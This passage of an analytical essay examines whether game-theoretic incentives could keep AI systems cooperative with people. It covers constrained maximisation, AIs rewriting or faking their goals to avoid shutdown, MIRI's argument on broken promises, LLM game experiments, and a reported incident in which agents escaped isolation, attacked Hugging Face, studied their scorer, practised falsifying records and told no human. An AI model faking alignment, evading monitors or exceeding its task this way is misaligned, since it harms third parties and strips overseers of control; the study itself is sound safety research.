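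- Constrained maximiser: 1 + *r* × *p* − (1 − *r*) × *q*
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2 × *r* × *q*

A constrained maximiser gains 1 from each successful recognition and loses 1 each time someone exploits it, while a straightforward maximiser gains 2 from each exploitation. The constrained maximiser therefore does better when

*p* / *q* > 1 + 1 / *r*

Mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth is. Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change these ratios.

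| Share of constrained maximisers | Required ratio of recognition to exploitation | Highest tolerable risk of exploitation if recognition succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 28% |
| 50% | 3 | 20% |
| 25% | 5 | 12% |
| 10% | 11 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.6% |

The disposition is therefore hardest to justify when it is rare. The first few AI systems to adopt it would seldom meet each other and would need to be very good at spotting cheats.

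Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation and still found it defective. He thought it arguably works only for one actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. One difficulty with a population of rational actors is that the formula above treats *r* as fixed. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they all choose. When recognition is five times as likely as exploitation, an agent should become constrained if it expects more than a quarter of the others to do so, and straightforward if it expects fewer. Either expectation can come true if everyone acts on it.

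A disposition to cooperate may also not last once the other side has done its part. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who receives help first has no selfish reason to return it. The other farmer foresees this and refuses to help, so both lose their harvests. A visible intention to return the favour doesn't solve the problem, because the farmer who is helped first could sincerely intend to help and still change his mind once his own corn was in.

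Gauthier answered that keeping the agreement is rational because the disposition was worth acquiring. His critics held to the usual view that an action is rational only if it is itself the best one available. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, also objected that the theory doesn't explain how an agent comes to internalise the disposition.

Self-modification could explain how an AI comes to have a disposition to keep agreements, since the AI might write it into its own code. But the AI could probably also remove it, and would do so after receiving the help if it still judged changes by its old goals. The disposition would last only if the rewrite made the AI value keeping agreements for its own sake, or made the disposition impossible to remove.

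The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that follow fixed rules of this sort. One, which approximates constrained maximisation, cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. Another, which he called reciprocal cooperation, does equally well against its own copies but exploits unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does.

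### When preferences themselves evolve

Economists have also studied how preferences evolve. In their models, agents act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which agents multiply. A preference that lowers an agent's payoff in a particular encounter can therefore still spread if it leads others to treat the agent better.

Suppose some AI systems dislike cheating so much that they value exploiting a cooperator at 1 instead of 3. When two of them meet, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because neither agent wants to cheat a partner who cooperates. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

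If all agents can see each other's preferences, those that dislike cheating can cooperate with each other and defect against selfish agents. They then do better than the selfish agents, like Robson's newcomers with their shared signal, however rare they are, as long as they settle on the cooperative equilibrium.

If preferences are hidden, an agent that dislikes cheating cooperates only when it expects more than half its partners to do the same. Suppose 80% of the population has this preference and cooperates. These agents get an average payoff of 1.6, while selfish agents get 2.6. Selfish agents multiply until the others fall to half the population and stop cooperating. Everyone then gets 1, and the dislike of cheating may survive, but only because it no longer affects behavior.

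Disliking cheating can be an advantage even when agents only sometimes see each other's preferences. Suppose agents see these preferences in 10% of encounters and defect in the rest. Those that dislike cheating still do slightly better than selfish agents, because they sometimes cooperate with each other and nobody exploits them. They lose this advantage if selfish agents can pass for them often enough, and Gauthier's condition again gives the limit.

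People benefit only if the visible preference concerns them. An AI's dislike of exploiting its customers helps it multiply only if customers, or other AI systems acting for them, can detect the dislike and choose that AI because of it. Otherwise its restraint only reduces its profits.

### Changing goals to become a better partner

Evolution changes preferences over generations, but an AI might change its own in a single step. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI should do this only if it expects the change to serve its current goals. The change will usually do so only if the AI cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its goals.

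When others respond to an AI's goals themselves, the AI can do better by changing those goals than by keeping them and acting as if they had changed. Suppose Alice's help is worth 3 to an AI, and the AI promises her a reward that would reduce its own payoff by 1. Alice knows the AI would gain by withholding the reward once she has helped, so she doesn't help and the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to break the promise, she helps, it gives her the reward, and it ends up with a payoff of 2, measured by its original goals.

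Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. The AI knows that they would not believe a promise to look after them, so it rewrites its goals to give their wishes and paperclips equal weight. It later adds the welfare of humanity, giving each of the three a third of the weight. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

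This shows how cooperation that began as a strategy could outlast the conditions that made it useful. The AI adopted a value because it feared shutdown, and kept that value after the fear had gone.

The outcome depends on the AI being unable to fake the change. Suppose the AI could make 100 paperclips if it kept its old goals and fooled the programmers, 50 if it really changed, and none if they turned it off. Faking would produce more paperclips on average if it had a better than even chance of success. The AI in the story decides against faking because, at its current level of intelligence, the programmers are too likely to catch it. A more intelligent AI might decide to fake the change.

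A referee asked in the paper's published reviews why the AI wouldn't just mislead the humans. Miller and colleagues agree that misleading them would be the AI's best option if it worked, but expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI that wanted trust might show its code, make its goals easier to read, or let a trusted program examine the code and report only the AI's goals. Its actions would also reveal something about its goals.

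Another referee doubted that observing an AI's goals would be enough, since an AI that can edit its goals could later edit them again. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that sincerely adopts new goals but first hides a virus that will later restore the old ones. After the change, the AI would want to find and remove the virus because it would prefer its new goals. The search would use resources, and others would still be unsure whether it had succeeded, so changing goals becomes less attractive.

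Even without a virus, an AI might give up its new goals in a bargain. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose. They agree, and the first AI ends up opposed to paperclips, which it originally wanted.

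An AI that adopted human welfare as a goal in a bargain could lose that goal in the same way if it later met a stronger partner that disliked people. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could prevent this by refusing any later change that would be bad as judged by its earlier goals. People would want such a rule to protect their share of the goals, but they would trust the AI less if the rule also gave its original goals a lasting veto.

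The ability to change goals can also make reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating. A person who cheats may lose business for years. An AI that cheats could afterwards rewrite itself to become trustworthy, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation, and others have less reason to expect that concern for its reputation will stop it from cheating. Once everyone knew that AI systems could make themselves honest, they would also suspect any that didn't.

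Some changes an AI could usefully make to itself would make it a worse partner for people. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to accept less than $80 can probably get $80. If both have this preference, they get nothing. An AI could also change its goals to make its threats more believable, or to make itself refuse blackmail.

An AI also wouldn't always want others to know that it couldn't lie. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one. If it can't tell which it faces, it raids only the surrounding fields. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the AI. If the attacker knows that the AI can't lie, the AI will announce that a strong castle is strong, and its silence will reveal a weak one, so it gets 5 on average.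 If the attacker knows that the AI might lie, it won't believe what the AI says about the castle, and the AI gets 8.

In very harsh competition, AI systems might try to become attractive allies by giving up almost everything they originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that the systems could end up with nearly the same goals, but those goals wouldn't necessarily favour people. A referee pointed out that when agents form alliances by averaging their goals, each gives its own goal less weight in return for the others adopting some of it. The combined goal therefore includes concern for people only if at least one of the agents already had it. The referee argued that if a paperclip maximiser represents humanity in these negotiations, humanity has essentially lost its say in the outcome.

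The same referee thought some AI systems might not need to change their goals. Under updateless decision theory, which is related to the logical decision theory described earlier, an agent acts on the plan it would have wanted to commit to at the outset. It could keep a promise that no longer benefited it without changing its goals first. Others would still need a way to tell that it reasoned this way.

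### Trusting a successor and trusting a stranger

In the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, Slepnev argued that cooperating with another AI and building one's own successor are versions of the same problem. In both cases, an AI must ensure that another agent acts in ways that serve its goals. It can't do this by predicting everything the other agent will do, because it can't fully understand an agent as powerful and complex as itself.

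Researchers call a version of this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. An AI that approves only successors it can completely understand has to make each one weaker than the last. Slepnev noted that Löb's theorem, which causes the obstacle, also allows programs like FairBot to cooperate, and he hoped this result could help solve the problem of successors. If he is right, a good theory of how AI systems cooperate would also explain how one AI can keep its goals through repeated upgrades, and neither problem would be much easier than the other.

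Commenters pointed out that an AI that builds its own successor knows what code it wrote, whereas a stranger can hand over fake source code. The AI can also run the successor in a simulated world and watch how it behaves before giving it any power. Another commenter replied that people who create other people have at best a vague idea of what those people will want, and that a successor with its own experiences soon becomes a separate agent.

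Testing a successor in a simulation also has limits. A much more intelligent successor might recognize the simulation. The builder could hide the outside world from the successor, but most of the values the builder would want to pass on are about that world. For example, an AI that wanted its successor to treat people well would find this hard to confirm in a simulation without people.

A builder has better evidence about its successor than a stranger does, but both need to predict the behavior of an agent that may be more capable than they are.

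If the problems are as closely connected as Slepnev thought, an AI that hasn't solved them has its own reason to delay a major upgrade, because the new version might abandon its goals. One commenter expected most agents to prefer small, safe improvements for this reason, but thought that early AI systems in a race with rivals would accept a high risk of failure. Competition could then remove the caution that would have given people more time.

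A solution could also exclude people. Slepnev suggested that two AI systems could agree on the design of a joint successor, build it where both could watch, and gradually transfer their resources to it. Another participant objected that almost every business deal he had seen involved some new form of cheating, and that each system could betray the other at the final step, when both were supposed to shut down. Even if AI systems learned to do this safely, people could take part only if they understood the successor's design or trusted someone who did.

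### Promises from a young AI

Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this problem to a bargain between people and an AI. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a young AI that is indifferent to people but that people can still shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would accept and then break the promise.

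Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not keep a promise out of honour, because human honour is an accident of evolution. People benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, but minds that kept them only when their reputation was at stake were hard to evolve. A general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training would arrive at the same shortcut. If training did produce some preference about promises, they expect that preference to take a strange form once the AI had finished modifying itself.

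Humans have also often stopped acting honourably once they became much stronger than the other side. Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans when they wanted the land and the tribes could no longer resist. There are also counterexamples, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Some European powers mostly kept their agreements, and many rulers generously rewarded their foreign supporters.

The AI would have no practical reason to keep the promise either, because nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it. They consider a case where both sides badly want a binding deal because a reckless developer is two months from building a second AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Even if the first AI could commit itself, people could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake, so the deal would fail even if the AI would have kept its promise.

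Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If the buyer can't tell them apart, the purchase makes sense only when the car is at least 80% likely to work. But the chance that the car works depends on the buyer, because clever salesmen can tell which buyers are easy to fool and bring out the broken cars for them.

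The buyer's skill therefore affects how honest the salesman is. Suppose the salesman paid $5,000 for the working car, which he can sell for a $3,000 profit, and nothing for the broken one. He makes $8,000 on the broken car if the buyer doesn't notice the fault and nothing if the buyer does. He therefore makes more on average by offering the working car when the buyer has more than a 62.5% chance of spotting the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think AI systems could have a reason to keep promises to agents that can identify promise-breakers, and that two superintelligences could probably identify them. People can't reliably tell which AI systems would break a promise, so they are in the position of the gullible buyer.

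It is plausible that people can't verify whether a young AI will stay cooperative, because they would have to predict the choices of the system it will become. That is harder than telling whether it is sincere now. The AI may also be wrong about what it will choose later, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. It could offer tools for checking its future behaviour, but people would then need to check the tools.

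Current models give the claim some support. In the vending-machine simulations, deceptive tactics that had largely disappeared from one Claude model returned in a later one. Those were separate models trained by a company, so the comparison with an AI that modifies itself is loose. But if developers can't count on good behaviour carrying over between models they trained, it is hard to see how they could count on it lasting through changes they neither made nor understood.

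The test accuracy people need also differs from the accuracy that would motivate the AI to keep its promises. Suppose the deal gives people 10% of all resources, and a test approves 90% of the AI systems that would keep it. An AI that will keep the deal has a 90% chance of getting 90% of all resources, for an expected share of 81%. The expected share of an AI that will break the deal equals its chance of fooling the test. If that chance is below 81%, the AI does better by becoming a promise-keeper. A fairly crude test is therefore enough to motivate the AI, provided that it must settle its disposition before the test and can't change it afterwards.

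People need a much better test. Suppose half of all young AI systems would keep the deal, and the test approves 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Then one in ten of the approved systems will break the deal. For that share to fall to one in a hundred, with the test still approving 90% of the systems that would keep the deal, it can approve no more than about 0.9% of those that would break it. Even a perfect test of an AI's present disposition gives neither side a reason to trust the deal if the AI can pass honestly and rewrite itself later.

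MIRI's argument is weaker against more limited deals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep their promises. People could ask for something the AI can deliver before it becomes powerful, such as evidence that another system is misaligned, and check the result. They could also make a deal with an AI that can't modify itself, so that the system they tested is the one that has to keep the deal. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves.

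People could also hand over power in small steps and stop if the AI breaks its word. This works while they can still take the power back. But an AI that plans to cheat has a strong incentive to behave perfectly until one more step would let it win, so its honesty in earlier steps is poor evidence of what it will do at that point. MIRI's premise therefore seems strong for an open-ended promise from an AI that will go on to rebuild itself, but weak for a specific promise that comes due while people can still check and respond.

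### What the disposition needs in order to last

An AI needs outside incentives to cooperate until it has really come to value people. If it only ever cooperates as a strategy, it needs them for as long as it exists.

1. Others must be able to see the change in time to respond. Capraro and Halpern (2016) model "translucent" players, who believe that others may notice when they switch strategy. For example, someone who decides to defect may look guilty. Under the standard payoffs, an AI that switches to defection gets 3 if its partner doesn't notice and 1 if the partner notices and defects too. In a single round, it therefore does better to keep cooperating if the chance of being noticed is above one half. This condition fails if the AI changes itself after the last inspection, hides a delayed trigger, or acts through a successor that nobody else has examined.

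2. The AI must expect to need others in the future, without knowing when that need will end. If both sides can calculate the date after which another meeting is too unlikely to matter, they will defect from then on, and the usual backward reasoning removes cooperation before that date as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how implausible such a calculation is for a shopkeeper and a customer, who would have to agree on the exact day. An AI that plans its own upgrades may have a much better idea of when it will stop needing people. It could keep that date secret, and people would go on cooperating after the AI had decided when to stop.

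3. Rivals must remain strong enough to respond. Miller and colleagues distinguish an AI that faces a few powerful agents, which has reason to become a better partner, from one that is by far the most powerful agent around, which doesn't. An AI that improves itself quickly could move from the first situation to the second before anyone reacts. Its chance of winning would then pass the point at which an attack is worth more than peace. The condition can also fail without any AI becoming dominant, if the rivals are willing to punish harm to each other but not harm to people.

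4. Pretending to have the disposition must be harder than having it. In a population of constrained maximisers, a perfect imitator gets 3 from each partner while a real one gets 2. Imitation is therefore unattractive only if keeping up the pretence lowers the imitator's payoff by more than 1 per encounter. It might do so if the imitator had to run extra code, submit to inspections or turn down profitable chances to cheat. But an AI that gets better at deception can keep up the pretence more cheaply, and unless inspectors improve as quickly, it will eventually do better by pretending.

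## What experiments and incidents with AI agents show

Most of the arguments so far assume that AI systems work out which behaviour benefits them and act on it. Researchers can test part of that assumption by having language models play the games that theorists analyse and asking the models to explain their moves. None of the game experiments described here includes humans as a weaker party that AI systems could exploit, so they are better evidence about cooperation among AI systems than about the safety of humans.

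### Do models follow the payoffs?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by leaving cooperation to the others. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. When the games lasted a single round, every model always defected, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned step by step first.

The researchers then changed the games in four ways. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, or new partners whose past behaviour they could look up. They could hand their decision to a mediator, or agree to a contract that moved payoffs from one player to the other depending on what each did. In theory, self-interested players can sustain cooperation under each of these changes.

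For example, a mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, and defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone. If one player uses the mediator, the other gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by refusing. A contract might make anyone who exploits a cooperator pay the victim 1.5. The exploiter would then get 1.5 instead of 3, and the victim 1.5 instead of 0, so each player would do better to cooperate whatever the other did.

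Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Cooperation from repeated play fell drastically when partners changed, which is discouraging for schemes that rely on reputation among strangers. When the researchers let higher-earning models become more common, cooperation under these mechanisms increased. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest.

The same models defected when defecting benefited them and cooperated much more when the rules rewarded cooperation, as the strategic approach requires. But the experimenters' software carried out every contract, and no player could overpower the mediator. Salib and Goldstein's courts could enforce contracts in the same way only while the courts were stronger than the AI.

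The length of the relationship should also affect how a selfish player behaves. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this in tournaments of 24 players. Each tournament began with two copies each of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The researchers told the models how likely each match was to end after any round. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next.

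The payoffs were 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. With these payoffs, as with the standard ones, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the probability of another round is at least one half.

| Continuation probability | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
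| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved roughly as the theory predicts. It almost stopped cooperating when games were likely to be too short for cooperation to be worthwhile, and it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini, a model of similar size and age, cooperated most in the tournament where it had least to gain from cooperating. People might prefer to deal with it, but competition had eliminated it by the third phase. Each tournament ran only once, so chance may explain some of these changes in numbers.

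Models also differ in how they react to cheating. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 always defected after its partner had defected once. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fontana and others that found earlier models especially forgiving compared with people. An unforgiving agent strongly deters cheating, but a single mistake can permanently end cooperation with it.

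GPT-4 also did badly in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. It couldn't match a partner who simply alternated between the two. This weakness is relevant because repeated games have many equilibria, and agents have to settle on the same one. Newer models may do better.

### Populations with mixed dispositions

If developers randomised AI systems' dispositions, some systems would be more cooperative than others. The closest experiments create this variety by instructing the models. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let the strategies compete. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models.

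Each model wrote 25 strategies of each kind and turned them into programs, which played each other for 1,000 rounds. The results set the payoffs in a simulated population of 12 agents, where successful dispositions spread until only one remained. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite. In others, eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive.

The table shows how many of the 500 runs in each condition ended with an entirely aggressive population. If payoffs made no difference, 33% of runs would end this way from an equal start and 67% from an aggressive majority.

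| Model and type of prompt | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after revising its strategies | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game disguised | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |

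When the prompt was direct, aggressive strategies did badly, and less aggressive ones often took over even when they started as a minority. The older Claude model had given almost the same result, with aggressive strategies taking over 4% of the time when the two types started in equal numbers. Errors removed much of the less aggressive strategies' advantage, perhaps by setting off the cycles of retaliation that tit for tat is prone to.

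The advantage also shrank when Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies. Aggressive takeovers rose from 12% to 59% in populations that began with an aggressive majority. But the rewritten aggressive strategies were much less aggressive than their label suggests. The gap between the cooperation rates of Claude's cooperative and aggressive agents fell from 56 percentage points to 16. Before the rewrite, two aggressive agents playing each other earned 1 per round, the payoff from constant defection. Afterwards they earned about 2.4. When Claude thought more carefully about how to be aggressive, it moved closer to conditional cooperation, at least between players of equal power.

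None of these agents punished others for harming a third party, so the experiment doesn't test hidden enforcers. It does show that the same mix of dispositions can develop very differently depending on how often agents make mistakes and how well they plan.

Cooperation was harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies for three 20-round games. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. The researchers then simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. When these users played in larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the population did badly overall.

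One of the games shows why. Each player can keep 1 or put it into a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 of the 1 it gave up in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A contributor in the larger group also can't withhold cooperation from one free rider without hurting the other 62 players.

Selection increased cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments and undermined it in these. The studies used different models and games, but the contrast fits the theory that competition favours cooperation when agents can identify a cheat and respond, and selfishness when they can't. An AI that cheats one person amid millions of daily transactions may be closer to the second case.

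A model's behavior also depends on which company trained it. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the most aggressive takeovers and GPT-5.4 Mini the fewest, which agrees with Payne and Alloui-Cros's finding that Google's models were more ruthless than OpenAI's. But Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Vallinder and Hughes, who tested older models in a game of donations and reputation, found OpenAI's model less cooperative than both Claude and Gemini. Models from several companies would probably have more varied dispositions than copies of one model, but developers couldn't assume that the differences would last into the next generation.

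There is also some evidence on agents that can read each other's programs, the setting in which copies should find cooperation easiest. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, this access made cooperation possible, but models wrote deceptive programs and ones that simply maximised their own payoff as well as cooperative ones.

### How much games reveal about incentives

A model may cooperate in a game because cooperating improves its score, or because it has read that tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results. Matches ended at random, and some opponents were other language models, which the older literature doesn't cover. The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, and in many of them discussed how long the match might last or what strategy the opponent was using. Models given identical prompts played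 very differently from one another.

This makes it unlikely that the models just repeated a famous strategy. They could still have recognised a textbook problem and applied the textbook's advice, which includes defecting when the game will probably end soon.

The wording of a game seems to affect how models play it, even when the payoffs stay the same. Zúñiga Bolívar also presented the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without any terms from game theory. Aggressive takeovers from an equal start rose from 2% to 24% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 3 to 10 percentage points with the other three models. Some of the difference may come from translating the strategies back into the original game. Even so, a model that cooperates in a recognisable prisoner's dilemma may not do so when similar incentives arise in its ordinary work.

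Matching human results at the group level isn't enough either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared a language model with people in repeated games on a network. The model reproduced the overall pattern, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off, but not the behaviour of individuals. A cooperative equilibrium depends on individual behaviour, since each agent keeps cooperating because of how the others would respond if it stopped.

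In many of these experiments, researchers instruct the model to maximise its score. A model that does this well has the competence needed for strategic cooperation, but its play doesn't show what it would pursue without that instruction or how it would act with real resources at stake. The best evidence about incentives comes from changing one relevant feature while keeping the description the same, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did with the continuation probability. By that test, some models respond to incentives in games and others hardly do.

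### How people treat cooperative machines

An equilibrium between people and AI systems also depends on what people do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews experiments on this. De Melo and co-authors (2016) and Karpus and co-authors (2021) reported that people were more willing to exploit machine partners than human ones and felt less guilty about it. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others, people cooperated less with a cooperative bot when they knew it was a bot.

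How much this would matter to a selfish AI depends on how long its relationships last. In the earlier population example, with a continuation probability of 0.9, tit for tat did better than constant defection once more than one partner in nine reciprocated. At 0.6, more than two in three would have to reciprocate. People's readiness to cheat machines could therefore remove an AI's reason to cooperate in brief dealings but leave it in place in long ones.

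Other results are less discouraging. The review finds that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people saw only anonymous totals for their group, the group's behaviour predicted whether they cooperated, but their partners' labels did not. In a 2026 simulation by Hintze and Adami, artificial agents that imitated other players made it easier for cooperation to take hold.

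Participants in laboratory experiments can lose little more than points or a small sum of money to a partner. People might treat an AI more carefully if it could do them serious harm or if they depended on its work. They might also try harder to control it, which Salib and Goldstein expect to lead to conflict.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face provides unusually detailed evidence of how a large number of AI agents behave together when nobody has designed a game for them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

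OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to extract a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs, so an agent with one of those tasks could pass only by cheating. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to leave messages. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

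Agents on the board joined the attack quickly. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before it started, over 90% took part. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed that a method of breaking in worked. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents clearly influenced each other, but imitation explains only part of their behavior. About 95% of those involved were copies of a single research model, so many could have reached the same decision independently. They also had similar aims. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn about or gain access to the program that would score them. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 mentioned helping or repaying others.

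Some agents gave up their chances of passing to get information for the others. One hesitated over an experiment that would probably end its task. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The hesitating agent seems to have gone ahead. The hope of future cooperation can't explain this, because an agent that ends its run gets nothing in return.

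Copies that reason about their similarity might help each other in this way. Training may also be a cause. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Many of the volunteers also believed they had little left to lose. An agent that still expected to pass prepared a similar experiment, then deleted it minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task was too high.

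Few agents objected to what the others were doing. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued attacking but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should use a hacked email account to ask a researcher for access to private data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. Judging by its username, the agent that vetoed it had itself found the first working Hugging Face credentials. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

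The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

Several proposals for keeping people safe assume that some AI systems would expose the others. None of the 700 attackers told a human. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of them all staying silent would have been less than one in a thousand. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so their silence may reflect a single disposition. The incident is strong evidence that having many copies of a model offers little protection, but much weaker evidence about a mixture of models from different developers. Nobody had offered the agents a reward for reporting, so the incident doesn't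 test the proposals to reward informers.

The agents also showed little fear of informers. They shared their discoveries with strangers. Some began to sign messages cryptographically, but only on the last day the investigators studied, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. One agent did consider keeping a method to itself, but because it worried that heavy use would lead to a fix. Informers can deter a conspiracy only if its members consider that they might be betrayed.

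The records behind these findings were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search them. The investigators warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could have misled them. It may have missed other refusals or attempts to raise the alarm.

The agents did worry about one kind of observer, the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without exploiting the flaw. They thought this method was useless because they expected the program to read the record of their actions and disqualify them, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

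Believing they had an observer made the agents distrust an easy way to cheat, much as the arguments about hidden supervisors predict, but they didn't give up cheating. They studied the supposed observer, practised falsifying their records, and broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the scoring worked. Doubt about who is watching can restrain an agent that can't resolve it, but these agents had time, computing power and hundreds of collaborators to help them try.

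## Does the equilibrium replace trained values or depend on them?

None of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face told a human, although a single early report might have stopped them. To protect people from the other agents, some of them would have had to be inclined to report, and someone would have had to instill that inclination. The strategic approach is attractive because it seems to spare developers the work of making AI systems care about people. Whether it does depends on how much training the equilibrium needs, and whether that training is easier than making AI systems care.

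### What developers would have to train first

An equilibrium that protects people doesn't start by itself. In the earlier population with a continuation probability of 0.9, conditional cooperators died out if they began as a tenth of the total. Neural networks that pursued their own payoffs mostly ended in mutual defection unless researchers had first taught them to cooperate with similar agents. Developers therefore have to give the first agents a disposition to cooperate.

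They also have to make those agents include humans among those they cooperate with. The payoffs don't encourage this, because AI systems earn slightly more by cooperating with each other and exploiting people. And some agents must punish offences against people even though punishing lowers their own payoff. Each of these is a training problem, much like making an AI care about people.

Even the self-interested majority must have goals that extend beyond the current task, because a threat of shutdown means little to an AI that wants only to finish that task. These AIs must also be patient. With a 0.9 chance of another round, grim trigger deters cheating only if an AI values each round at least 56% as much as the one before. Training shapes these traits too, so the claim that cooperation could be an AI's best strategy "whatever it values" is too strong.

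This argument shows that the equilibrium needs trained dispositions, but it doesn't show how many are needed or how good they must be. A country needs some honest judges and police officers, but it can manage even if everyone else is dishonest.

### Is a rough disposition easier to instil?

Suppose developers train ten AI systems separately, and a single badly trained one could cause a disaster. If training gives each system the right values 90% of the time, the chance that all ten have them is only about 35%.

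Suppose developers need only two enforcers among the ten. An AI tempted to exploit a person in front of one of the other nine has a 22% chance of facing an enforcer, just above the 20% that deterred it in the earlier example. If a training method produces an enforcer only half the time, the chance of getting at least two is about 99%. So the strategic approach can tolerate much less reliable training, provided that training fails independently in each system and that the other systems try to avoid punishment and can't tell which systems would inflict it.

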